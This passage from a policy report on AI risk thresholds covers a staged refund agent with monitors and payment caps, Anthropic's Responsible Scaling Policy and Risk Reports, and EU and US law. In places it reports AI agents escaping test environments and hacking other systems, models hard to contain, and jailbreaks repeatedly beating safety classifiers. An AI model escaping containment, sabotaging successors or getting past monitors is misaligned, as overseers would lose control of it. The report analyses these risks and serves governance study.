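- A search of whole flights finds no collision that the system causes when sensors are perfect.
- Simulations with realistic sensor errors and pilot delays show a risk ratio at least as good as that of TCAS.
- An operational trial reveals no serious problem.

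Outside those speeds and encounters, the aircraft should keep using TCAS.

### The refund agent: stage it

A large American version of the refund shop receives 100,000 customer requests a day, most of them questions about deliveries, and pays about $15,000 a day in legitimate refunds. All figures in this example are illustrative. Before any tests, the owners decide to tolerate an average of 20 wrong refunds a day and a loss of no more than $25,000 on any one day. They set a separate limit for wrong refusals, which they measure by rechecking a sample.

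The shop can define payment limits exactly, but not what makes a coat look worn. It can absorb or recover most losses, and a disputed refund can usually wait for a clerk. The supplier updates the model often. Fraudsters are certain to attack. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* (2026), from the British security institute RUSI, warns that they now need to fool only the AI. In 2025–26, Britain's fraud-reporting agency recorded a 370% rise in reports that identified AI as an enabler of the fraud.

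Given these answers, the shop needs a proved limit on payments, plus testing and a monitor for everything the limit doesn't cover. The payment system won't enforce the policy by itself. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that the tools in realistic customer-service tests often accept any correctly formatted request, so a forbidden action succeeds without an error message. The shop's guard is a separate program, and its engineers have proved that the agent can never pay more than $200 in one refund or $20,000 in a day.

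A limit on single refunds is easy to write. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives an example a few lines long that permits a refund only if the amount is below 1,000. But a rule that checks each refund separately would allow a thousand refunds of $999. A daily cap needs a running total, and the proof must cover refunds that arrive at the same moment. Otherwise, two refunds could be checked against the same total and both go through. The guard should also block payments if it breaks down, as the design in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) does. These checks add little delay. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a typical check took less than a millisecond with 32 agents running at once.

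The agent wrongly approves 1 request in 1,000. The monitor catches 95% of those and also flags 1% of all other requests. If clerks decide every flagged case correctly, an ordinary day looks like this:

| | Calculation | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong approvals by the agent | 100,000 ÷ 1,000 | 100 |
| Wrong approvals the monitor catches | 100 × 0.95 | 95 |
| Wrong refunds paid | 100 − 95 | 5 |
| Most they can cost | 5 × $200 | $1,000 |
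| False alarms | 99,900 × 0.01 | 999 |
| Cases for clerks to review | 95 + 999 | 1,094 |

If the monitor fails completely, the agent pays 100 wrong refunds, which cost at most $20,000. If fraudsters also find a message that always works, the agent might approve 10,000 wrong refunds, but the guard still limits the total paid to $20,000. The monitor lowers the expected loss, and the proof guarantees that this limit holds whatever the agent, the monitor or the fraudsters do.

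The $20,000 cap can delay legitimate refunds, because the guard can't distinguish them from wrong ones and has to count both. On an ordinary day, legitimate refunds and undetected mistakes together come to at most $16,000. During an attack, fraudsters could use up the whole cap early in the day, and every honest customer would then have to wait for a clerk. A shop with $500,000 of legitimate refunds a day would need a much higher cap, or one that excludes refunds for goods the warehouse has already received and inspected.

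At two minutes each, the reviews take about 36 hours of work a day, or roughly five clerks. If each review costs $2, the monitor pays for itself as long as the average wrong refund is above about $23. The monitor also covers rules that the guard cannot check. One example from *PolicyGuard* (2026) is whether the customer explicitly confirmed a booking, which a program that receives only the payment request cannot determine. A monitor that reads the whole conversation can look for this, but *PolicyGuide* (2026), which presents such a monitor, warns against making it the only control on high-stakes actions.

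The figure of 5 wrong refunds a day depends on measurements, so the shop should also calculate a cautious one. Suppose clerks recheck 30,000 requests and find 30 wrong approvals. With 95% confidence, the true rate is no higher than about 1.36 in 1,000. Suppose too that the monitor catches 190 of 200 known wrong refunds. Its true miss rate could then be as high as 8.3%. Taking both at their worst gives

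100,000 × 0.00136 × 0.083 ≈ 11 wrong refunds a day

This is still below the limit of 20, but it assumes the clerks never make a mistake. If they approve 7% of the wrong refunds the monitor sends them, about 9 more go out each day and the total reaches 20. The decision therefore depends as much on the clerks as on the AI, so the trial also has to measure the clerks' error rate, by mixing known wrong refunds into their queue.

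The shop decides to release the agent in stages. The agent starts with 2,000 requests a day and a cap of $1,000, and clerks recheck everything for 15 days, which supplies the 30,000 requests. If the cautious estimate for full volume is within the limit, the agent moves to 20,000 requests a day with a cap of $5,000, and later to all requests. The shop sets the conditions for each step before the first begins.

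### A model that could help someone cause mass harm: refuse public release

Suppose a developer has a general-purpose model that, in tests, gives experts useful help with making a biological weapon. The developer wants to offer it to 100 million people, with monitors that block dangerous conversations.

The model's unsafe outcome cannot be stated exactly. A person understands "Do not help anyone make a weapon", but the same laboratory advice may help a vaccine researcher or a murderer, and an attacker can split a plan into questions that each look innocent. The harm is irreversible. Refusing to answer is a good fallback only if the monitor detects the danger. The model has a huge number of users and changes often, and the few users who pose the greatest risk are trying to defeat its safeguards.

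The method that worked for refunds was to multiply the number of attempts by the chance that each gets through. With invented but arguable figures, it gives this:

| Illustrative quantity | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 1 | 1,000 |
| Chance that the safeguards fail during an attempt | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Chance that the model's help then leads to a disaster | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
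| Disasters a year | 1 in 10 million | 10 |

The results differ by a factor of 100 million. Experience narrows the range very slowly, because a year without a disaster rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above three a year. A single number calculated from a middle value for each row would mostly reflect the choice of those values.

Better monitors help less than their test results suggest. Anthropic's first classifiers let through 4.4% of a fixed set of artificial attacks. If every new attempt had that chance, independently of the others, someone who tried 50 times would succeed with a probability of

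1 − 0.956⁵⁰ ≈ 90%

Closing an account after a few blocked attempts would lower this figure, unless the attacker can easily open another. There is also no equivalent of the $200 cap, because one short answer might give the attacker the step they were missing.

Staging also gives much weaker evidence here than it does for refunds. If 1 user in 10 million is a serious attacker, the full release would reach about ten of them. A first stage with a million users would have only a 10% chance of including one, so a first stage without incidents would provide almost no evidence about the full release.

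The developer refuses to release the model publicly, and in particular to publish the weights, since nobody could take them back. It can still give access to a limited number of identified researchers who need the model, running it on its own servers and having people read the records. This doesn't produce a reliable risk figure either, but it limits the possible attackers to a small number of known people. Everyone else can use a model without the dangerous ability, which keeps much of the benefit.

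One objection is that a competitor may release a similar model anyway, so refusing to deploy loses the benefits and prevents little harm. This objection is serious if a similar model is already available to everyone. If the release is only a prediction, every developer can make the same argument, and by acting on it they will together cause the release they predicted. The developer should reconsider its refusal when skilled testers, given time and full access, can no longer get meaningful help from the model. Public impatience or a year without incidents is not enough reason.

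### Rules for withdrawal and re-approval

People find it hard to switch off a system once customers and colleagues depend on it, so the rule for withdrawing it should be set before deployment and leave little to argue about. Under such a rule, if a named measurement passes a stated level, a named person moves the work to the fallback within a stated time. The system then stays off until someone outside the team that runs it accepts new evidence.

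For the refund agent, the rule could have three triggers:

1. If the agent reaches the daily cap, it stays off until a manager has examined that day's payments. Without this rule, the shop could lose $20,000 every day, or $7.3 million a year, without breaking the cap once.
2. If clerks confirm more than 115 wrong approvals a day, averaged over a week, the shop returns to the previous stage. On the cautious figures for the monitor and the clerks, about 20 others are then getting through each day.
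3. If clerks confirm fewer than 50 in a day while requests stay at their usual level, the shop sends all refunds to clerks until it knows why. The normal number is about 90, so the monitor has probably stopped working.

The collision-avoidance system needs a stricter rule, because its proof rules out some failures. A single disagreement with the original table at a grid point means the proof, the program or the hardware is faulty, and operators should return to TCAS at once. Investigators should also examine any manoeuvre that brought two aircraft closer together. They would have the data, because TCAS and ACAS X automatically broadcast a report whenever they recommend a manoeuvre, and regulators and researchers collect these reports.

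The developer of the dangerous model should suspend access for everyone after one confirmed case in which someone gets past the safeguards and obtains seriously dangerous help. It should do this even if nobody has used the help, because a suspension that came after the harm would be too late to prevent it.

Updates need a rule too. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) recommends a principle from DO-330, an aviation standard for the software tools that engineers use in certification. A tool needs new approval after any change, however small it looks, that affects the relationship between the tool's output and what the certification has to show, but not after other changes. For an AI system, this means asking which pieces of evidence an update could make untrue.

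| Change | Collision-avoidance system | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| New network or language model | Recheck every grid point, rebuild the corrections, and repeat the search of whole flights and the simulations | Repeat the trial of 30,000 requests and the monitor's test. The proof of the caps still holds. |
| New code in the guard or the correction system | Repeat the check of every grid point on the new code | Prove the caps again |
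| Wider use | New simulations and flight trials for the added speeds or aircraft | New trial for the added products or languages, starting at the first stage |
| New screen layout or logo | None, if pilots see the same advice | None, if customers and clerks see the same information |

The supplier may replace the refund agent's language model every month, and the shop has to repeat the statistical work each time. The separate guard keeps the worst-day limit in force during these changes, so an urgent security fix can go live before the new trial is complete, as long as the agent drops back to the $1,000 cap in the meantime.

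The dangerous model needs new tests of what it can do after any further training, because training for one purpose can improve other abilities. It also needs them when it gains a new tool, such as access to laboratory equipment, even if its weights stay the same.

### Common errors and how they show

Good engineering can make it easy to mistake a reliably enforced rule for a correct one. *NOMOS* (2026) notes that an automatic check carries out a faulty rule exactly as written. To expose such faults, *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a system of fixed rules for agents' tools, recommends scenarios from independent authors and mutation tests. In a mutation test, someone deliberately introduces an error into a rule to see whether any test fails. For example, if someone changes the $200 limit to $2,000 and every test still passes, the tests weren't checking that limit.

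Other errors leave signs that an outsider can look for in the records:

| Error | How it shows itself |
|---|---|
| Engineers prove single pieces of advice and claim that the whole flight is safe. | The safety case contains no description of how the aircraft moves. |
| The shop limits each payment but not the total. | Many refunds come in just under the limit, at $199. |
| Managers take a lack of error messages as proof that the agent follows the policy. | The logs are clean, but rechecking a sample of refunds against the policy finds violations. |
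| Managers take fewer alarms as good news. | Alarms fall after an update, while complaints and losses do not. |
| The deployer counts on a fallback that cannot cope. | The queue grows overnight, or clerks start approving cases in a few seconds. |
| Someone sets the tolerable risk after seeing the results. | The document that sets the limit is newer than the test report, and the limit is just above the measured rate. |
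| The team exempts "minor" updates from re-approval. | The version in use is not the version in the safety case. |
| A developer reports one figure for the risk of mass harm. | Nobody can name the data behind it, and a reasonable change to one assumption moves it a thousandfold. |

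## How AI developers set their own thresholds

The developer in the last example had no usable figure for the risk when it refused to release a dangerous model. The companies that build the most advanced models also lack such a figure. They base release decisions mainly on capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they require stronger safeguards.

A failure rate is a useful measure of an aircraft part's safety because the part does harm when it breaks. A language model can do harm while working correctly, for example by giving accurate laboratory advice to a murderer. How often such harm occurs depends on how many people are trying, what equipment they have and whether the police notice them. A developer knows little about any of this and has very few past attacks to learn from, but it can test what a model is able to do before anyone outside the company uses it.

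### From a tolerable risk to a level of ability

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because they directly limit the harm people care about. One of their examples is a limit on how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. Because it is hard to tell whether a model meets such a limit, they recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds.

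Suppose, using invented figures, that a company decides its model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophic biological attack. It guesses that 100 people a year with some scientific training would seriously try, so the model may raise each one's chance of success by at most 1 in a million. No experiment can detect a change that small. The company therefore chooses an ability that it judges would raise the chance by far more, which is guiding a science graduate through the whole process. It can test for that ability with volunteers and harmless tasks.

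If the company has guessed wrongly and 1,000 people would try, the permitted increase falls to 1 in 10 million, but the capability threshold might well stay where it is. This makes capability thresholds useful when all the available estimates are poor. The disadvantage is that a company can set a capability threshold without ever stating how much risk it accepts, as OpenAI did.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports an emerging consensus among its member companies on a core capability threshold for biology.

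### Anthropic's four thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, took effect in July. The policy pairs each threshold with an argument that any developer of a model that reaches it should be able to make.

| Threshold | What crosses it | What the developer should argue |
|---|---|---|
| Known weapons (CB-1) | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use a chemical or biological weapon. | Individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. |
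| Novel weapons (CB-2) | A well-funded team can use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise need. | The same holds for well-funded attackers. |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely heavily on AI systems that have wide access and could plausibly commit serious sabotage. | The systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. |
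| Automated research | AI can replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress. | Neither users, thieves, employees nor the models themselves become likely to cause a catastrophe. |

The full definitions are more exact than those in the table. A novel weapon counts under CB-2 only if it could do at least as much damage as COVID-19, and the team must be able to take it from design to release. "Double the pace" means two years of normal progress in one. If better algorithms and more computing power normally multiply the effective computing behind a model by 9 in a year, they would have to multiply it by about 81 in a year.

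The required arguments are much less exact. Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" that harm does not become "significantly" more likely, and attaches no number to either word. It used to rely more on fixed requirements. In October 2024 it stopped requiring prespecified tests and asked instead for a case that the model was far enough below each threshold. It also dropped a sixfold safety margin, because nobody could confidently predict how much margin a model needed. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced lists of safeguards for future models with the arguments it now requires. Anthropic had found the lists too rigid, which is plausible because models change every few months. But outsiders cannot check whether an argument is strong in the way they could check whether a company had run a named test or installed a named safeguard. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what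 makes a good risk assessment, and would prefer outside bodies to judge the assessments.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is an example of such an argument. Its case on misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, has eight main claims. These include that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment. The claims partly back each other up, since a catastrophe would require both a badly misaligned model and a failure to stop it. This is a safety case in the sense used earlier, but it expresses likelihoods in words where an engineer would want probabilities. If one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 20 and another takes it to mean 1 in 1,000, the same argument will justify different decisions.

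### Safeguards that have to be switched on

Anthropic treats its leading models as past the lower biology threshold, CB-1. Its plan for such models includes classifier guards, which monitor conversations and block dangerous ones. These guards must be at least as robust as Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which let through a few per cent of artificial attacks. The plan also includes checks on trusted users who get exemptions, payments to outsiders who find jailbreaks, and protection against theft of the model weights.

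Anthropic also set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined. It announced in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had reached the goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated attack system with rewards it had offered between April and September. This is a better standard than a fixed set of old attacks because the test improves as attackers do, but Anthropic graded the result itself.

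The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's biology classifiers did not run on conversations with its contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, a gap Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report. Contractors are fewer and easier to identify than the public, which limits the danger. But any estimate of residual risk for those eleven months was wrong if it assumed the classifiers covered all traffic. Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering the gap on their own, so the episode shows one benefit of requiring companies to write these reports.

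### Risk Reports and outside reviewers

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In it, the company must estimate the risk that remains from each danger after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify that risk. Company experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the company's case relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models.

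At least 200 Anthropic employees see the unredacted report, and outsiders see a redacted version. Anthropic must obtain a full external review only if the redactions hide something important and the report covers a model past the automated research threshold. The Trust may also ask for a review, but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report.

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, and afterwards expected the company to change the public version. METR also reviewed the next report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

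METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests how much such a review can tell the public. METR received extensive private data and could publish its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the removal and list some of what was missing. Readers therefore have an outside expert's word that the company's conclusion is reasonable, which is worth much more than the company's own word, but they cannot check the reasoning.

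The automated research threshold has been especially hard to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling out an earlier version of it required more subjective judgement than the company would like. In July it changed the definition again, so that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools speed up research but other factors slow it down enough to leave overall progress unchanged. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3. Under the July definition, even a factor of 3 would not by itself show that the threshold had been crossed.

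In documents published with Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had met it, based on its overall progress and the models it expects to build. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both can be true, because the first judgement is about one model and the second is about where research is going. The policy allows for expected as well as observed progress. But the duty to obtain a full external review applies to models that cross the threshold, so it is unclear whether a finding about future models triggers that duty.

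### Why Anthropic stopped promising an absolute level of safety

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model unless it could keep the risk from that model at an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped that promise. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following the recommendations if other developers do not.

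Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

Whether a pause would backfire depends on how customers and competitors respond. Suppose two developers have a million users each, and the careful one's models create 1 unit of risk in total while the careless one's create 4. If the careful developer stops and all its users switch to the competitor, total risk rises from 5 to 8. If only a tenth of them switch, it falls to 4.4. In this example, a pause increases risk only if more than a quarter of the careful developer's users switch. The calculation omits two other effects: the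 careless developer could no longer learn by copying the careful one, which favors a pause, and the careful developer might have to give up some safety research, which counts against it. Anthropic's argument is therefore plausible, but version 3.0 does not require the company to show that the facts support it in a particular case before going ahead. The company does have to publish an analysis of its competitors if it acknowledges that the industry's risk is high and relies on marginal risk to justify continuing.

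Some promises to delay remain, and they depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a model past the automated research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

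Neither promise applies when several companies are closely matched and one of them is careless. Competitive pressure is strongest in that situation, which may well be the usual one. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in cases that neither promise covers.

Critics and supporters disagree mainly about whether the old promise was ever believable, and less about this gap. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, argues that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not keep. It supports the Risk Reports but notes that they still depend largely on what the company chooses to disclose. Its main concern is that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments and offer nothing in return.

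*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped devise such policies in 2023, explains that the old promise was meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards as well as to limit risk. A company that may not train its next model without a certain protection has a strong reason to build it. Anthropic hopes that public goals will create similar pressure, but if it misses a goal, it faces some embarrassment rather than the loss of a product.

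### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) are also based on capability thresholds. OpenAI has two levels, "High" for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier and "Critical" for models that could open new ones. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and designs its tests to raise an alert before a model reaches them.

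| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers safeguards | Ability to help with weapons, heavy reliance on AI in sensitive work, or the pace of AI research | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement | Critical levels in areas such as weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI research |
| What counts as sufficient | A strong argument that catastrophe does not become significantly more likely | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | A safety case that the risk is down to a manageable level |
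| Who signs off | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group; the board can overrule them | Internal governance bodies |
| What happens if the test is failed | The two officers decide; the company must delay only in the cases tied to competitors | No deployment until the safeguards suffice; at the Critical level, safeguards are needed during development too | No public launch until the governance body accepts the safety case |

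OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the firmer written rule for a failed test, but the difference may be small in practice. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that it said so publicly and kept its own protections stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind warned that the benefits to society of some of its precautions would outweigh the drawbacks only if other developers took them too. All three companies let their own officers judge what is sufficient, and none states what probability of disaster it would tolerate. A company that judges its own product by a vague standard can pass almost any test, so it seldom has to apply the strict rule for failure.

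The companies also base these judgements on different evidence. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* looked at the biology tests the companies described when they released models. Questions with fixed answers that a computer can mark made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Such questions are the easiest way to compare models over time, but they are weaker evidence of whether someone could carry out a long project with the model's help, which is what the thresholds are about.

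### The decision on Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026 Anthropic concluded that its newest model had not crossed CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons.

Mowshowitz quotes evidence mainly from a trial in which people worked with the model for up to 16 hours and graders assessed their reports. The trial had two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths (a group of metals).

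| Finding | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Graders thought the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. | The model saves experts a lot of time, and more than Opus 5.5 did. |
| 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without it. | The same, in the users' own opinion. |
| No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. | The plans would probably not have worked. |
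| The model cited research of little relevance and overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work. | It lacks the judgement of a leading specialist. |

If 16 hours is two working days, the participants worked about seven times as fast as the graders thought they could have alone. But the test for CB-2 is whether the model can replace a rare specialist from design to release, and helping people quickly produce a plan that would fail does not meet it. On this evidence Anthropic's conclusion looks right, and Mowshowitz agrees with it.

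Mowshowitz questions how Anthropic reached its conclusion, because the company did not make clear what score would have counted as crossing the threshold. Each model does a little better than the last, and the company decides afterwards whether the improvement is enough to matter. Mowshowitz is not convinced that this method would detect a sudden jump in advance. Participants in the trial also had trouble with the software around the model, so the results may underestimate what a team with better tools could do.

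*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the same decision for the previous model, Mythos 5.1, also agreed with the conclusion and criticised the evidence. The human trials may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. In one automated test of RNA sequence design, human participants had two to three hours, while the model had a million tokens, worth about $50. The reviewers estimated that this gave the humans between two and ten times the model's resources. Models often do better on hard problems when given more tokens, so the test may have measured the token budget as much as the model's ability. The reviewers were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no outside check of its biology findings before release, although it had arranged one for automated research.

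One modest option would be for a biology organisation to do what METR (2026) did with Mythos 5.2. METR tested the model before release, without payment, and wrote a summary that Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* argues that this kind of infrastructure is needed before a model becomes dangerous, because biological ability is harder to observe and measure than hacking ability, and companies or governments would otherwise have to improvise.

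The definition of CB-2 also makes it easier to conclude that a model has not crossed the threshold than that it has. Nobody can ethically test whether a team could build and release a new weapon, so all the evidence concerns parts of the process. The company can conclude that a model falls short by finding just one part that it does badly. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2, based on how far a model removes particular obstacles. For example, if Anthropic had decided beforehand that saving more than ten working days would trigger extra precautions, Opus 5.5 would have stayed below that threshold and Mythos 5.2 would have crossed it. The exact number would be somewhat arbitrary, like aviation's hundred equal shares, but the company could not adjust it after seeing the result.

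Anthropic could still have released the model if it had crossed CB-2. In that case, the company's own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as those for CB-1 to a wider set of uses, and to advise governments on detecting the most likely threats. The industry-wide recommendation is stricter, and would probably require security at the fourth of the five levels defined by RAND, the American research institute. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 acknowledged some uncertainty about its verdict that the model was below CB-2, and the company kept the existing biology safeguards on the public version.

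Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) likewise describes one model released in two forms. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for biology and hacking. Organisations that do biomedical or security research can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions. This resembles the limited access recommended for the dangerous model in the last example, but here the public version has the same abilities, so its safety depends on the classifiers as well as on the verdict about CB-2.

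### Doubts inside the companies

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to Axios, both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees think the problem can be solved, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

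These doubts are compatible with the published assessments, because Anthropic's August report covers models up to 15 July and the employees are talking about newer ones. A press report of what insiders believe is weaker evidence than a test result, and it doesn't show how many of them share the belief. But employees have used the models and seen results that the companies leave out of their public documents. Since they have the best information, a board should find out why they doubt that a model can be made safe before it accepts a strong argument that it can.

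Keeping a model inside the company prevents the public from misusing it, but Anthropic told Axios that this does not make the model safe. Employees could misuse it, thieves could steal it, and a misaligned model with access to the company's research could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Anthropic's policy covers some of these risks by requiring the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has already analysed. The August report, for instance, disclosed an unreleased system called Model 2, which the company had no plans to sell. But the 30 days begin only when Anthropic makes that determination, and by then its staff may have been using the model for some time.

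Six days after the Axios report, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The policy lets the company pause whenever it sees fit and sets no test that it must pass before resuming releases.

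## What the law assigns to developers, deployers and regulators

Anthropic decided for itself when to pause its releases, and it will decide when to resume them. The laws now in force on advanced AI models leave most such decisions to the developer. It must assess its models, publish documents about them and follow its own rules, but no law limits the probability of a disaster. In aviation, by contrast, the regulator sets the limit and the manufacturer must show that its aircraft meets it.

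| Regime | Who chooses the acceptable risk | Who produces the evidence | Who judges it | Who monitors use | Who can stop deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (duties start December 2027) | Developer | Developer | Usually the developer; an outside body for some products | Developer and deployer | National authorities; deployers must suspend use if they see a risk |
| EU, general-purpose models | Developer, which must justify its criteria | Developer, often with outside evaluators | Developer first; the European Commission can review | Developer | European Commission |
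| California, SB 53 | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, which reports serious incidents | No official, on grounds of risk alone |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, which reports serious incidents | No official, on grounds of risk alone |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Developer | Developer | Developer; from 2028 an auditor checks compliance | Developer, which reports serious incidents | No official, on grounds of risk alone |
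| Aircraft in the US | Regulator | Manufacturer | Regulator, partly through the manufacturer's staff | Manufacturer, airlines and regulator | Regulator |
| Driverless cars in California | Company, subject to the state's approval | Company | State | Company and state | State |

### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies some uses of AI as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and sorting emergency patients by urgency. Handling refunds is not one of them, so the shop's agent would mostly fall under ordinary consumer law.

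Suppose a company sells a triage system to hospitals. Article 9 of the Act requires the company to identify the risks from intended use and foreseeable misuse, reduce them as far as technically feasible, and judge that the residual risk is acceptable. The company must also test the system against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" it defined beforehand. But the Act sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. If one company accepts 8 missed emergencies per 10,000 patients and a competitor accepts 20, both may comply if each can defend its choice.

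For most of the listed uses, the developer also certifies its own compliance. An outside body takes part mainly where product law already requires one, as it does for many medical devices. National authorities can later order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system. Article 82 lets them require action even on a system that complies with the Act if they find it still presents a risk. The developer therefore makes the first judgement about acceptable risk, and a public authority can overrule it once the system is on the market.

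Under Article 26, the hospital, as deployer, must follow the developer's instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. It must also monitor the system in operation. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and tell the developer and the authorities.

These duties are sensible, but the hospital can meet them and still give patients little protection. In Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts, testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. A trained nurse who approves hundreds of triage decisions a day may do no better. The Act requires developers to help overseers stay aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output, but it doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

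None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices (National Law Review, July 2026). A hospital that buys a triage system today can still write the same duties into its contract.

### General-purpose models in the European Union

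The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Developers who don't sign it must comply by other means.

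The Code comes closer than any of the American laws to requiring a deployment threshold. According to a comparison of company policies by the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, the relevant measure has signatories set clear and measurable thresholds for each systemic risk, justify them, and add a safety margin in case their estimates are wrong or a safeguard fails. Under the next measure, they may go ahead with a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable.

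The signatory still chooses the threshold, and a measurable threshold can be a poor one. For example, xAI's August 2025 framework required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The Future of Life Institute points out that xAI did not connect this limit to any particular threat. The limit is easy to test, but nobody can tell from it how much more likely the permitted answers would make an attack.

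The European rules have more force because the Commission can now challenge a company's judgement. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

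The Commission began by requesting information about companies' safety practices. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, interviewed in Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), said the requests went out about three weeks after the powers began. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reportedly received them. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

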